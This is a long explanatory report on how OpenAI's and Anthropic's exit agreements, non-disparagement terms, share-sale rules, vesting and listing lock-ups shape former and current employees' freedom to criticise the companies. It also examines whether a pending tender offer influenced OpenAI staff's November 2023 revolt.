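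The 2017 employee wanted to announce that OpenAI had released him, but his email had not lifted his duty to keep the agreement's terms secret. He worried that he could not even admit there had been anything to release him from, so he wrote to the human resources department for permission and got it.

This makes it hard to tell how many people OpenAI released. The LessWrong post estimated that over 500 former employees might have signed such agreements, and counted only five who had publicly reported their release. It suggested that OpenAI had not written to everyone. That is possible, but the estimate came from an incomplete list of former staff, not from signed agreements, and many people would see no reason to discuss their old contracts on a forum. The secrecy clause could also explain part of the gap. The five reports do show that OpenAI released some former staff.

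### What "never clawed back" leaves open

OpenAI's claim that it never took back vested equity is plausible. It is consistent with Kokotajlo's case and with that of the man who hired a lawyer, because OpenAI switched to a different threat against him. If the claim is true, then as of May 2024 nobody had lost vested units for refusing to sign or for criticising the company.

This is weak evidence of restraint, because OpenAI had a reason to cancel units only when someone refused to sign or broke the agreement. If 500 people left and 497 signed and kept quiet, the company would have had only three occasions to carry out its threat. The actual number of refusals is unknown. The LessWrong post names several people besides Kokotajlo who had not signed or were not bound by the agreement, but OpenAI may never have asked some of them to sign.

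The claim also covers only cancellation. OpenAI could have kept someone out of every share sale, or bought back her units against her will, and still truthfully said it had not clawed anything back.

A threat can also work without being carried out. If losing a given percentage of their wealth hurts people equally however rich they are, a departing employee with 85% of her wealth in OpenAI units, as Kokotajlo had, would give up about 17% of everything she owns to remove a 10% chance of having those units cancelled (1 − 0.15^0.1). Signing a form and avoiding public criticism would probably seem a small sacrifice by comparison.

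Yet not everyone who signed was thinking about their equity. The METR researcher had sold all of their OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest, and was fairly sure it had never occurred to them that OpenAI could take it back or block its sale. They felt held back from criticising AI companies mainly by confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over colleagues and collaborators, and a wish to remain a neutral expert. This is the recollection of one person who had already sold, but it suggests that some former employees would have stayed fairly quiet even if OpenAI had never mentioned their equity.

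## How has OpenAI decided who may sell shares, and when?

OpenAI promised in May 2024 not to cancel anyone's vested units, but it did not promise to let everyone sell them. The former employee who asked about forced sales that month also asked whether the company would "exclude current or former employees from tender events under any circumstances". Others had similar worries, and OpenAI circulated an internal overview of its share sales to calm them. CNBC obtained the overview and described it in a report on 11 June.

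### The rules up to June 2024

OpenAI held three tender offers between mid-2021 and March 2024. The first was in mid-2021, the second ran from April to June 2023, and the third began in November 2023, the month Altman was briefly removed as chief executive. Current employees, who could sell up to $10 million, went first. Former employees, who were limited to $2 million, typically followed months later. Former employees who had joined competitors formed a third class and dealt directly with OpenAI or with an investor it had approved in advance.

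OpenAI had some reason to worry about confidentiality, because in earlier offers it had shown sellers detailed financial data and details of Microsoft deals still under negotiation. But neither that concern nor its practical reasons for later dates explain why former employees' limit was five times lower than current staff's. If the buyers' money ran short, OpenAI could have reduced former employees' sales after seeing how much current staff wanted to sell, the method it later adopted.

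OpenAI told CNBC that all eligible holders had been offered the same price, whatever they had signed. They could still have been allowed to sell very different amounts, and on different dates. The statement also seems to conflict with the company's exit papers, which warned people who didn't sign that "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Both could be true if OpenAI never carried out that threat, or if it didn't count people who refused to sign as eligible.

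OpenAI's contracts also contained a forced redemption clause. It let the company buy out any "Assignee" at fair market value, "at any time and in its sole and absolute discretion", CNBC reported on 24 June. In such contracts, an assignee usually has a claim on the money but not a member's other rights. Some holders worried that OpenAI could use the clause to take back their equity. OpenAI's equity sold for $210 a share in December 2024 and about $430 in October 2025, so a holder bought out for $2 million at the earlier price would have missed a gain of about $2.1 million.

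### Two holders with $20 million each

Suppose a current employee and a former employee each have $20 million of vested equity. Both sell as much as the old limits allow in two rounds, the share price stays constant, and there is no cutback.

| | Current employee | Former employee |
|---|---|---|
| Sold in the first round | $10 million | $2 million |
| Sold in the second round | $10 million | $2 million |
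| Total cash before tax | $20 million | $4 million |
| Equity still unsold | $0 | $16 million |

The former employee would need eight more rounds to sell the rest, so at one round a year she would depend on OpenAI's decisions for another eight years. Her colleague could resign after the second round, and the company would have nothing left to withhold from her.

The lower limit would not necessarily make her poorer. If the price doubled between the two rounds, she would end up with $4 million in cash and $34 million in equity, and her colleague with $20 million in cash and $10 million in equity. If the price halved, she would have $4 million in cash and $7 million in equity, and he would have $15 million in cash. OpenAI's price has mostly risen, so some former employees probably gained from having to wait. But she can't pay a lawyer with equity she can't sell, and when the price doubles,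 more of her wealth depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

### What OpenAI changed in June 2024

OpenAI reversed several of these rules within two weeks of the first report, under pressure from its staff. One employee had just resigned and written on the internal Slack that his trust in the leadership was "completely broken". CNBC saw the new policy, which OpenAI had sent to holders through its equity management software.

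Under the new policy, current and former employees and advisers would all have the same sales limit, and former employees would sell at the same time as current ones. Those who had joined competitors could take part in the ordinary tender offers on the same terms as other former staff. OpenAI evidently accepted the risk to its confidential information, which suggests that the separate channel had never been essential. The company also promised to "not enforce any provision" forcing holders to sell at fair market value, and to revise its documents to match.

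OpenAI still favored current staff in one way, since any cutback to a sale would fall first on people who had left. It also still decided whether and when to hold a sale. It aimed to hold about one a year, depending on how the company and the market were doing.

The former employee who had written in May therefore got a clear answer about forced sales but only a partial one about exclusion. Giving all sellers the same limit protects only those whom OpenAI allows to sell. The changes CNBC reported did not remove the condition that sellers must comply with company policies "as determined by OpenAI", and OpenAI did not promise that it would never hold public criticism against an equity holder.

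### The sales since then

OpenAI staff have had at least four more chances to sell.

| Sale | Buyer | Amount and company valuation | Who could sell | Limit per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | SoftBank | Up to $1.6 billion at $157 billion | Current and former staff with stock granted over two years earlier | $10 million, of which former staff were sure of only $2 million |
| By August 2025 | SoftBank | $1 billion at $300 billion | Employees, on terms not made public | Not known |
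| October 2025 | Thrive Capital, SoftBank and others | $6.6 billion at $500 billion | Current and former staff, subject to a two-year rule | $30 million |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | About $7 billion at $852 billion | Current and former staff | Not known |

OpenAI first applied the new policy in the sale of December 2024. About 400 current and former employees qualified, according to Goldman. OpenAI employed more than 2,000 people at the time, so the two-year rule excluded most of the staff. Everyone who qualified had the same $10 million limit and the same deadline of 24 December. OpenAI guaranteed that current employees could sell up to that limit, but it guaranteed former employees only $2 million, which had previously been their maximum.

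This priority mattered only if people offered more shares than SoftBank would buy. Suppose former employees held $800 million of the $2 billion that was eligible, and everyone tried to sell all of it. Current staff would have sold all $1.2 billion of theirs, leaving $400 million of SoftBank's $1.6 billion for former staff, who would have sold half of what they offered. With a pro rata cutback, everyone would have sold 80%. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) puts the sale at $1.5 billion, slightly less than SoftBank was willing to spend. If that is the amount people actually sold, and not the size OpenAI first planned, nobody needed to be cut back.

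Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, mentions that SoftBank had recently completed a separate purchase of $1 billion of employee shares. Nobody seems to have reported whether former employees could take part, or on what terms.

For the much larger October 2025 sale, OpenAI raised the limit from $10 million to $30 million because investors asked it to, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Under that limit, both colleagues in the example could apparently have sold their whole $20 million at once. Roughly 75 of the more than 600 sellers reached the limit, according to The Currency's *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket*. Those 75 received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total, and the others averaged no more than about $8.3 million each.

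OpenAI had allowed staff to sell more than $10 billion of stock in that round, but they sold less than two-thirds of that amount. A person familiar with the deal told Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX*, that this could show confidence in the company's future. Taxes and the hope of a better price are equally good explanations. Because sales fell short of the limit, OpenAI had no need to apply its rule giving current staff priority in oversubscribed offers, so that rule has perhaps never reduced how much a former employee could sell.

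Reports disagree on whether the two-year rule means two years of working at OpenAI, as Clark describes it, or two years of holding the shares, as The Decoder does. Under The Decoder's version, a researcher who resigned over safety after 18 months could sell some of her shares six months later, if there were a sale. Under Clark's, she would be excluded from tender offers and would have to wait for a listing or a change of rules.

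Walter reports that in August 2026 OpenAI bought the equity with its own money, at the valuation set in its March funding round. Outside investors had bought the shares in the two previous tender offers. This time OpenAI chose who could sell, set the price and paid for the shares, and it knew more about its prospects than most of the sellers did. By November it was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), 47% higher than the valuation used in August. OpenAI may not have foreseen the rise, and nobody had to sell, but an employee who needed cash in August could not seek a better offer elsewhere.

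Even these large sales cashed out only a small part of the staff's equity. Reuters' *OpenAI Earmarks $50B for Employee Stock Grant* (2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had given out $80 billion of vested equity and set aside another 10% of the company for future grants. Reuters could not verify those figures. If they are right, the October 2025 sale covered about 8% of the vested equity.

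### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

OpenAI seems to have kept its promise of equal limits in the sales whose terms are known. In 2024 it gave former employees the same $10 million limit as current employees, subject to the exception it had announced. Reports of the $30 million limit in 2025 mention no lower limit for former employees. Both groups sold at the same time in each of those rounds. We know only that former employees took part in the August 2026 sale, so OpenAI could have brought back a lower limit for them.

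The conditions for the SoftBank sale appeared to allow former employees who had joined a direct rival to sell, but there is no confirmed case of one who did. Goldman noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, would "seemingly" have qualified. Anthropic declined to comment on whether any of its employees were selling.

There are no known cases of OpenAI using forced redemption since it promised not to. It also promised to revise its contracts, but it is unclear whether it did, because no revised version appears to have become public. OpenAI has since reorganised its for-profit business as OpenAI Group, a change that closed in October 2025. At closing, current and former employees and investors other than Microsoft held 47% of the new company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The new shares probably came with new contracts, which may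 have dropped the old redemption clause or replaced it with a similar one. Shareholders can check their own contracts, but job applicants have to rely on what OpenAI tells them.

Whether the sale rules are a policy or a contract would matter most if OpenAI fell out with its employees. In June 2024, OpenAI reversed the rules within two weeks, in its employees' favour. If the rules are still only a policy, it could reverse them again just as quickly.

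### Donations to charity

The June 2024 changes did not cover donation rounds, which OpenAI had held in 2021 and 2022. Field's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had told employees early in 2024 to expect another round soon after that year's tender offer, then put it on hold indefinitely. By the time of the report, OpenAI had announced a new round, which a person familiar with the matter called about 18 months late. Former employees with eligible shares could take part, although OpenAI had expected in 2024 to exclude them.

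Some would-be donors had fewer units left to give by the time the round opened, because OpenAI had kept its plans on hold and then given them little notice. They also had less time to decide than the 20 business days a tender offer requires, even though OpenAI strongly recommended getting professional tax or financial advice. Donors who still had units could give more with each one, since a unit was now worth about $483, up from $430 in the October sale.

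OpenAI's reasons for the long gap are not well documented. *OpenAI employees say company has thwarted efforts to donate equity*, an unsigned summary of a 2025 press report, attributes it to the company's wish to control who owned its shares and to the chief financial officer's decision to finish fundraising and restructuring first. The summary also raises the possibility that OpenAI did not want AI safety charities among its owners. That would be serious for employees who hoped to fund such work, but the summary offers no evidence for it, and the restructuring alone could explain the delay.

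### Faster vesting

OpenAI shortened its vesting cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the December change was meant to encourage new employees to take risks. She presumably meant ambitious projects, but the change also helps a new employee who wants to object to something.

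If an employee with an $8 million grant that vests monthly over four years resigns after five months, she keeps about $833,000 in equity now that there is no cliff. Under either of the old cliffs, she would have left with nothing. But if OpenAI still requires two years of service before anyone can sell, she can't sell any of it until the company lists its shares. Abolishing the cliff therefore also gives her a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI after she leaves.

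### Plans to list

OpenAI would no longer make most of these decisions if it went public. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially filed for an IPO, which lets regulators review its finances before the public sees them. It had not chosen a date and said that "it may be a while because there are things we want to do" that would be easier as a private company, according to Eadicicco and Duffy (2026), in *OpenAI files for IPO*. It did not say what those things were. The filing gave it the option to list sooner if that turned out to be better.

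Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* explains that companies typically list six to nine months after a confidential filing, which would put OpenAI's listing between December 2026 and March 2027. The same article reports that OpenAI planned its 2026 tender offer partly to relieve employees' need for cash. Giving staff some money now makes it easier for the company to stay private longer. The private funding reported in November also makes listing less urgent. If OpenAI waits, a former employee who wants to sell will need the company to hold another tender offer and let her take part in it.

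## Did a pending share sale influence the OpenAI staff revolt of November 2023?

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff were weeks away from selling equity in a tender offer led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital when the nonprofit board that governed the company dismissed Sam Altman. The investors could still back out, so the dismissal put the sale at risk. Nearly all of the staff threatened to resign, and Altman was back within five days. The board was supposed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit, so it matters whether staff fought its decision partly to protect their payout.

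### From the dismissal to the sale

Earlier in 2023, Thrive had invested in OpenAI at a valuation of $29 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that in October Thrive led a deal to buy employee shares at a valuation of $86 billion, nearly triple the earlier figure. The offer was due to end in early December, and the buyers had not yet wired the money.

The board dismissed Altman at noon on Friday 17 November, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his board seat and resigned the same day, as did the head of research and a few other researchers. Thrive reportedly put its purchase on hold within hours and suggested it would go ahead only if Altman returned. On Saturday, *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the sale was in doubt. Employees could therefore read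 about the risk to their payout two days before they signed anything.

By Saturday evening Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had prepared the paperwork for a new subsidiary that could take in Altman's team, according to court documents described by GeekWire. On Sunday night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he would hire Altman and Brockman, and the company told OpenAI's staff that it had jobs for all of them.

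On Monday, employees sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and Altman came back. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, reported over 500 signatures that morning from about 700 staff. By Tuesday at least 725 had signed, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). That was about 94% of the staff, whose number turned out to be nearer 770.

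Altman got his job back late on Tuesday. The Information then reported that the share sale was back on track, with investors planning to buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more. The sale had closed by mid-February 2024 at the original $86 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

### What the staff stood to lose

The cash from the sale was only a small part of what employees had at stake. During the crisis, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, exchanged texts with Altman and Nadella about the cost of paying employees for their equity. He put it at $25 billion, or $29 billion including the vested shares of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, according to evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI reported in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). The planned sale would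 have cashed out about 4% of the $25 billion. Spread over 770 people, $25 billion is about $32 million each, though a few early employees surely held far more and recent hires far less.

Suppose an employee had $3 million of vested equity and expected to sell $1 million of it in December. If the sale had failed and the valuation had fallen back to $29 billion, she would have had about $1 million of equity and no cash. Most of that loss would have come from the fall in the valuation, which would have hurt her even with no sale planned. But the planned sale set a price for her equity and a date when she could sell some of it, which made the loss much easier to picture.

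Microsoft's offer could have made up for some of this. Nadella later confirmed the $25 billion estimate in a deposition. GeekWire describes it as the cost of matching pay and unvested equity, but the alternative figure with Sutskever's vested shares suggests that it covered vested equity too. The estimate was in private messages, while employees had only a verbal promise that Microsoft would match their compensation. Some of them doubted it, according to Best of AI's summary of a Business Insider report from December 2023. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, also publicly offered to match the cash and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned.

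So staff could threaten to leave without expecting to end up poor, but they could still expect to do better financially if Altman returned and the sale went ahead.

### The case that money drove the signatures

Shontell wrote on the day of the letter that the share sale was "as good as dead" without Altman and that employees had a lot to lose. As she understood it, one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft the letter. Business Insider attributed the draft to longtime employees, who had the most influence and the most money at stake. Both accounts may be true. In either case, people with a large financial interest wrote it, but that does not explain why hundreds of others signed.

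The Business Insider report is the closest thing to direct evidence from the signatories. According to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), current and former employees told Business Insider that they had not wanted to work for Microsoft, partly because of its slower corporate culture and partly because they would have lost money. In Wccftech's account of the same report, a former employee called the threat to join Microsoft a bluff. If most signatories were bluffing, they wanted to restore the company they had, along with its $86 billion valuation. However, the report relied on only a few of the more than 700 people who signed.

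Helen Toner, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, said in a 2024 interview on The TED AI Show (*What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*) that she thought staff had been led to believe the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back. Some were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer, she said, while others loved their teams or cared about the work. She did not attribute the revolt to money alone, even though she had reason to play down any support for Altman on the merits.

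Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, said in the interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* that employees wanted Altman back because "they all have an interest in the for-profit". She was inferring this from their incentives and did not claim to know what any particular employee was thinking.

The 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit added little on ordinary employees' motives. Questioned by Musk's lawyers, Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee who testified for the company, confirmed that his equity was worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026). That is a reason to be careful with his 2026 testimony about OpenAI, but it doesn't explain why people signed a letter in 2023. The jury decided against Musk because he had sued too late, so it made no finding on employees' motives.

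### Other reasons to sign

Some employees acted out of loyalty before Microsoft had announced its offer, when they had no safe alternative. By Friday night several researchers had resigned and, as Microsoft's chief technology officer wrote to colleagues that weekend, a "whole horde" of others had told Altman and Brockman that they would too. Those who resigned were giving up unvested equity, although they may have expected investors to fund a new company under Altman.

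Carter (2023), in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk*, took it as a sign of loyalty that some signatories could lose their work visas by quitting. This is weaker evidence, because signing did not commit anyone to resign. Signatories who expected the board to give in, or Microsoft to sponsor a new visa, were not risking much.

The board's silence is a stronger explanation. It had accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving examples, and the signatories complained that it had provided no evidence, according to PYMNTS. Nadella couldn't get a clear answer from the directors either. Former director Tasha McCauley testified in a deposition that the directors were meanwhile hearing that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

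In her deposition, McCauley confirmed six specific complaints by the board, four of them about safety. She said that Altman had stalled on adding a safety expert to the board, wrongly claimed safety approval for three changes to GPT-4, failed to disclose a test in India carried out without a joint safety review, and misreported legal advice on whether a later model needed such a review. Staff might have judged the dismissal differently if they had known this in November 2023. Without this information, even an employee with no equity could reasonably have thought that the board had acted recklessly.

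Many also feared that the company would collapse. Sutskever, who was a director, voted to dismiss Altman while holding about $4 billion of vested equity. Three days later he signed the letter because, he testified, he "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed". His original vote suggests that his equity didn't determine his decision. His reversal is consistent with wanting to protect his money, but also with wanting to protect a company he had spent eight years building. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports that staff had also put pressure on him over the weekend.

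Peer pressure probably grew with every signature. Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressed to sign, and Toner said in her 2024 interview that people were afraid of going against Altman. Someone deciding on Tuesday could see that at most about 45 colleagues were holding out, and that Altman might soon be their boss again. The financial reason to sign also grew with each signature, because the equity of those who stayed would be worth very little if 700 people left.

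### How a payout can work against a safety decision

The board's decision put every shareholder's payout at risk only weeks before the share sale, which made employees' ordinary interest as shareholders urgent. The sale could therefore influence employees without anyone at OpenAI threatening them.

Thrive's reported condition comes closer to a threat, but it came from a buyer, not the employer. Thrive had a commercial reason for it, since few investors would buy shares at an $86 billion valuation in a company whose chief executive was gone and whose researchers were leaving. The employee with $3 million of equity was under much the same pressure as if someone had intended it, because she would be paid if Altman returned and probably not otherwise.

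The pressure then reached the directors through the staff. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility" of the threat to leave and gave Altman more leverage (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The board could legally dismiss Altman, but it could not make anyone stay and work for his successor. Employees with equity had good reason to side with the investors, and the board had no money of its own to cover their losses.

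OpenAI's exit agreements kept individuals quiet, but in November 2023 employees spoke out, and equity may have influenced which side they took. An employee who privately agreed with the board would have been opposing an outcome that most of her colleagues expected to make them rich.

The directors might have met less resistance if they had waited until the sale closed. Employees would then have had some cash, and Thrive could not have withdrawn. But most of the employees' equity would still have been unsold, and a delay would have given Altman more time to find out what the board was planning.

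### Evidence that could separate the explanations

| Evidence | What it could reveal | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature rates among staff with and without equity to sell | A large gap would point to the sale | No, though OpenAI could probably compile it |
| The order in which people signed | Whether large holders led, or whether most people followed their managers | Only rough totals at a few points in time |
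| Messages between ordinary employees that weekend | Whether they discussed the sale, the board's reasons or pressure from colleagues | Hardly any; the published court files mostly concern executives, directors and Microsoft |
| Resignations after the sale closed, matched to what each person sold | Whether people with doubts had stayed for the money | Some departures are public, but individual sales are not |

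Even complete records might not settle the matter, because so few people refused to sign that it would be hard to test any explanation by comparing signers with non-signers.

The high number of signatures limits how much the sale can explain. OpenAI still had a one-year vesting cliff in 2023, so employees hired within the past year had no vested equity to sell. Only about 45 employees did not sign, so if there were 200 recent hires, at least 155 or so signed with nothing to gain from the December sale. The actual number of recent hires is not known, but it almost certainly exceeded 45, since OpenAI was growing fast after the launch of ChatGPT.

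Those recent hires still had unvested equity that would lose value if the company collapsed, so they had a financial reason to sign too. The pending sale probably made some employees more determined and gave Thrive a way to pressure all of them. But a revolt of this size could well have happened without the sale, because the board had explained so little and Microsoft had made the threat to leave believable.

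## How has Anthropic handled exit terms and share sales, before and after its listing?

Anthropic also asked some departing staff not to criticise the company, but says it never put their vested equity at stake. Co-founder Sam McCandlish explained its position on the forum LessWrong in July 2024, six weeks after OpenAI released most of its former staff from their non-disparagement clauses.

### Silence in return for severance

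McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He conceded that this conflicted with the company's mission. He said Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June, nine days after OpenAI's memo to its own former employees. He also said that anyone who had signed the terms was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

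An Anthropic employee who refused to sign could lose her severance pay, but according to McCandlish she kept everything she had already earned. OpenAI's standard papers had put what employees had already earned at risk. Severance is usually worth only a few months' pay, though that can matter a great deal to someone with no other income.

McCandlish's promise covered only safety concerns, and it is not always clear what counts as one. For example, a former employee who thinks that managers misled staff about a product launch may or may not be raising a safety concern. McCandlish also admitted that some agreements had been unclear about whether signatories could reveal them. One former employee replied that his had clearly forbidden him to mention that it existed, though Anthropic had since released him from it.

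Anthropic says that vested equity was never at stake. Outsiders can test this more easily than OpenAI's claim that it never clawed anything back, because it is a claim about contract terms, and any former employee whose contract put vested equity at risk could publish the contract. None appears to have done so.

In October 2024 Anthropic added two commitments to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. It would not use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns, and anyone bound by a non-disparagement clause would be free to disclose that clause. Anthropic can revise the policy on its own and has done so several times since, so a departing employee is safer relying on the wording of her own agreement.

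### Share sales while Anthropic was private

In its 2025 buyback, Anthropic let eligible staff sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million per person, at the $61.5 billion valuation from its March funding round, The Decoder reported. The dollar limit affected only people with more than $10 million in shares. Someone with $50 million, for example, could sell only 4% of her holding.

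Former Anthropic employees had the same limits as current ones. OpenAI had promised equal limits only in June 2024, under pressure from its staff. But the two-year service rule probably excluded many of Anthropic's 800 or so employees, since the company was only four years old and growing fast.

Anthropic launched its next sale in February 2026. It was much larger and halved the service requirement to 12 months. This time outside investors bought the shares, at a valuation of about $350 billion, according to Bloomberg. That was roughly Anthropic's valuation in that month's funding round, before adding the $30 billion it raised. A researcher who had resigned after 18 months could not have sold her shares in 2025 and would have had to wait for the 2026 sale.

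Holders sold about $4.66 billion of shares, less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that buyers had lined up, so as a group they were not desperate for cash. They also had good reason to wait. Anthropic's valuation reached $965 billion in May, and shares that sold for $1 million in April, at $25.91 each, were worth $3.2 million when the company listed in November.

But the total is weak evidence of any one person's need for money. A few rich holders who kept their shares could account for the whole shortfall, even if hundreds of junior colleagues sold everything they were allowed to. If the offer capped each person's sales, as the 2025 buyback did, some people may have wanted to sell more. Staff with less than a year's service could not sell. Because of the shortfall, Anthropic did not need to scale back sale requests, so it never had to decide whether current or former staff should sell first.

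Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* cites a report by The Information that Anthropic's sales and buybacks came to billions of dollars but were smaller than OpenAI's. People who missed them had few other ways to sell. Anthropic said it did not permit special-purpose vehicles, which pool several investors' money for one purchase, to buy its stock. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) reports that some vehicles got around this by signing agreements, which a company can hardly detect, with authorised holders. Axios expected little enforcement, because a legal fight could have delayed the listing.

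Axios also mentions that under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a company needs shareholders' agreement to restrict transfers of shares they already own. But a private company could make employees' agreement a condition of joining its next tender offer, and someone who needed the money would probably sign.

### The listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The offering started at 980 million shares. The underwriting banks then bought another 147 million, bringing the total to 1.127 billion by the time the offering closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026).

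Ordinary staff seem to have sold almost none of the shares in the offering. Existing shareholders supplied only 23.6 million shares, and Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that each of the seven co-founders planned to sell about $260 million worth. At $78, the top of the price range Anthropic first announced, the founders' sales would account for nearly all of the 23.6 million. At the final price, each founder's sale came to about $280 million. The founders therefore received cash from the offering itself, while their employees had to sell on the exchange.

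On 18 November, before trading began, US regulators declared Anthropic's registration statement effective. This met the last condition for vesting the restricted stock units of the many employees who had completed the required service. Until then, Anthropic could have delayed vesting by postponing the listing.

### Who can sell during the lock-up

Companies use lock-ups to stop insiders from selling so many shares at once that the price collapses. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages over a year, whereas a traditional one ends for everyone on the same day, often after 180 days. The quantities below come from the prospectus Anthropic published before setting the final price, as reported by Financial Express. The calendar dates are counted from 18 November.

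| When | Most shares that can become available | Whose shares, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 316 million | Current and former employees and consultants, and directors and officers who are not founders |
| Four dates from 15 December to 2 February | About 1.3 billion in total | Include smaller shareholders, with under 0.5% of the company |
| Just after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion | Include a further 35% of employees' shares |
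| Five later dates after those results | About 2.4 billion in total | Not broken down |
| Just after the results for early 2027, or on 17 May if sooner | 3 billion | Include up to 29% of the founders' locked-up shares |
| Ten later dates in 2027 | About 4.9 billion in total | Not broken down |
| Just after the third-quarter results, or on 18 November 2027 if sooner | 1.9 billion | Include the rest of the founders' shares |

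These are upper limits, and many holders will keep their shares. The final figures may also differ slightly. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* puts the December release at up to 303 million shares, compared with 299 million in the earlier prospectus.

Employees and directors could sell 10% of their locked-up shares on the first day. If the 316 million shares are that 10%, the group held about 3.2 billion locked-up shares, worth some $260 billion at the listing price. Former employees, including any who had resigned over safety, could sell on the same day as current ones, whereas in OpenAI's early tender offers they had to wait months longer. It is less clear whether former employees also share in the 35% release after the annual results, because reports of it mention only employees.

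A current employee with 100,000 vested shares can sell 10,000 on the first day, which would bring in $830,000 before tax at $83 each. She can sell another 35,000 after the annual results in early 2027, while the other 55,000 stay locked up for longer. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

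Whether Anthropic can change these dates for individuals matters for critics who hold its shares. In most lock-ups, shareholders promise the underwriters that they won't sell before a set date, and the underwriters can release someone early. Press accounts of Anthropic's lock-up do not specify who could grant such a waiver. A waiver could reward a favoured shareholder with an earlier sale, but the company would need some other power over a critic's shares to delay hers.

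### Selling by written plan

10b5-1 plans are named after the US rule that allows them. An employee must adopt her plan when she has no inside information that would move the share price. If she learns something confidential later, the sales can still go ahead, because she decided on them before she learned it.

Usually only executives and some finance and legal staff sell shares through preset plans. Most employees of listed companies can instead sell during short periods after each set of results, according to Mint's *Anthropic may require all employees to follow preset stock sale plans*. In July 2026, the article relayed a report that Anthropic was considering preset plans for all employees. By November, Anthropic had decided to require them for most staff after the 10% and 35% releases. The details come from Business Insider and from Teresa Greenip, a wealth adviser to Anthropic employees,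 whom Mint quotes.

According to them, employees can set up a plan only during a five-day period around the quarterly results. US rules then require at least 30 days before the first sale, and Anthropic makes many employees wait 60. If the employee with 100,000 shares adopted a plan on 10 May 2027 and had to wait 60 days, she could not sell under it until 9 July.

This makes it harder for employees to sell their shares before criticising the company. At a company with ordinary trading periods, an employee who had lost confidence in its safety work could sell all her shares in one day after the results and publish her criticism the next week. At Anthropic she has to commit to her sales about two months ahead. If she spreads them over a year to reduce the risk of a bad price, she will still own shares throughout that year, and any criticism she makes during it could lower the price she gets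 for the rest.

Anthropic may also have some room to treat people differently. It is not clear how the company decides who waits 30 days and who waits 60, or whether it can refuse a plan. Making a critic wait the extra month would be a nuisance compared with excluding her from a private sale, but refusing her plan would be serious.

Reports of the rule mention only workers, so it probably does not apply to former employees. If so, once their shares are out of the lock-up, former employees can sell whenever the exchange is open, which gives them more freedom than current employees have.

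### Which levers survive a listing

| Lever | While Anthropic was private | Since the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding someone from share sales | Anthropic decided who could take part | Disappears as the lock-up releases her shares |
| Lower limits or later dates for former staff | Possible, though the 2025 buyback had equal limits | No company limit on a former employee once her shares are released |
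| Delaying the listing that restricted stock units required | Possible | Gone |
| Loss of unvested equity on leaving | Yes | Yes |
| Cancelling vested equity | Anthropic says it never tied this to criticism | Depends on each contract, as before |
| Rules on how current staff sell | Each sale had its own terms | Trading plans for most staff |

The listing weakens the most effective forms of leverage over former employees. By late 2027, a former employee should be able to sell all her vested shares without asking Anthropic for anything. Former OpenAI staff still depend on tender offers to sell their shares, and Altman says OpenAI has delayed its listing to address safety concerns.

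The change is smaller for current employees, who still lose their unvested equity if they resign or the company dismisses them. In the earlier example, that loss was by far the largest cost of speaking out. A listing would not have helped Jacob Coxon, who left before any of his equity had vested.

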